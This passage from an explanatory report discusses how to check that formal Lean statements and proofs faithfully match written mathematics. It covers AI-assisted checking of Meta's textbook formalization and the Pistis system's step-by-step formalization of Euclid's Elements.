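The most reliable remedy is for experts to read the formal statement and its definitions. A shared library reduces this work, because many people can check a definition once and everyone can then use it. For example, the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in mathlib. But people read slowly, and Hales reports on a new project that aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code, which would give them much more to read.

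Developers have therefore tried using AI models as readers. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with AI models doing most of the checks for faithfulness. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users soon found serious mistakes. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but a reader, Jack McCarthy, could not find one of these without a fatal error. AI can still help if a person tells it where to look. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare Lemma 8.6 with the Lean code, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes.

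Another remedy is to have a model translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that this translation can be unfaithful too. For example, a model that sees the name `FermatsLastTheorem` might write out the famous theorem instead of the false statement beside it. The comparison can expose a mistake, but agreement between the two texts is weak evidence that the Lean statement is faithful to the original.

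Definitions can also be tested by their consequences. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition that gives it any other number is wrong. Statements can be tested by trying to refute them, and substituting zeros refutes the misstated Fermat theorem. In the textbook example, asking for a proof that m exists would have exposed the default value. These tests are useful because Lean can check them, but somebody has to choose them, and a wrong definition may pass every test anyone thought of.

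In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a system called Pistis to make the formal proof follow the written one. They tested it on the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. One proposition in these books is that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid assumes that the sides differ, cuts the longer one down to the length of the shorter, and derives a contradiction. Lean would also accept a different, short proof that reflects the triangle onto itself.

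Pistis first divides the text into steps and writes a formal claim for each. It then searches for proofs of these claims without changing them. The result has to meet five conditions, in addition to compiling:

| Condition | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| The steps cover the whole written proof | a program |
| Each step makes one assertion | human experts |
| The formal assertion and its assumptions match the text | human experts |
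| The formal assertions come in the same order as in the text | a program |
| The formal proof has already established each proposition that a step cites | a program |

When Pistis cannot prove a claim, it tries to refute it. The work uncovered at least 52 gaps in Euclid's proofs, including two wrong citations in the English translation. In a proposition about triangles, for example, Euclid writes "Let AB be greater" without explaining why the other case can be proved the same way, so the formal proof has to supply the reason. Mao and colleagues argue that a formal proof cannot be completely faithful to the text, since it would not compile with the gaps left in. In 127 blind reviews, people favoured the Pistis proofs 2.89 times as often as those from an earlier project.

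Pistis needs experts to judge whether each formal assertion matches the text. It also takes the formal statement of the theorem as given, so a mistake there would carry over into a proof that follows the text step by step.
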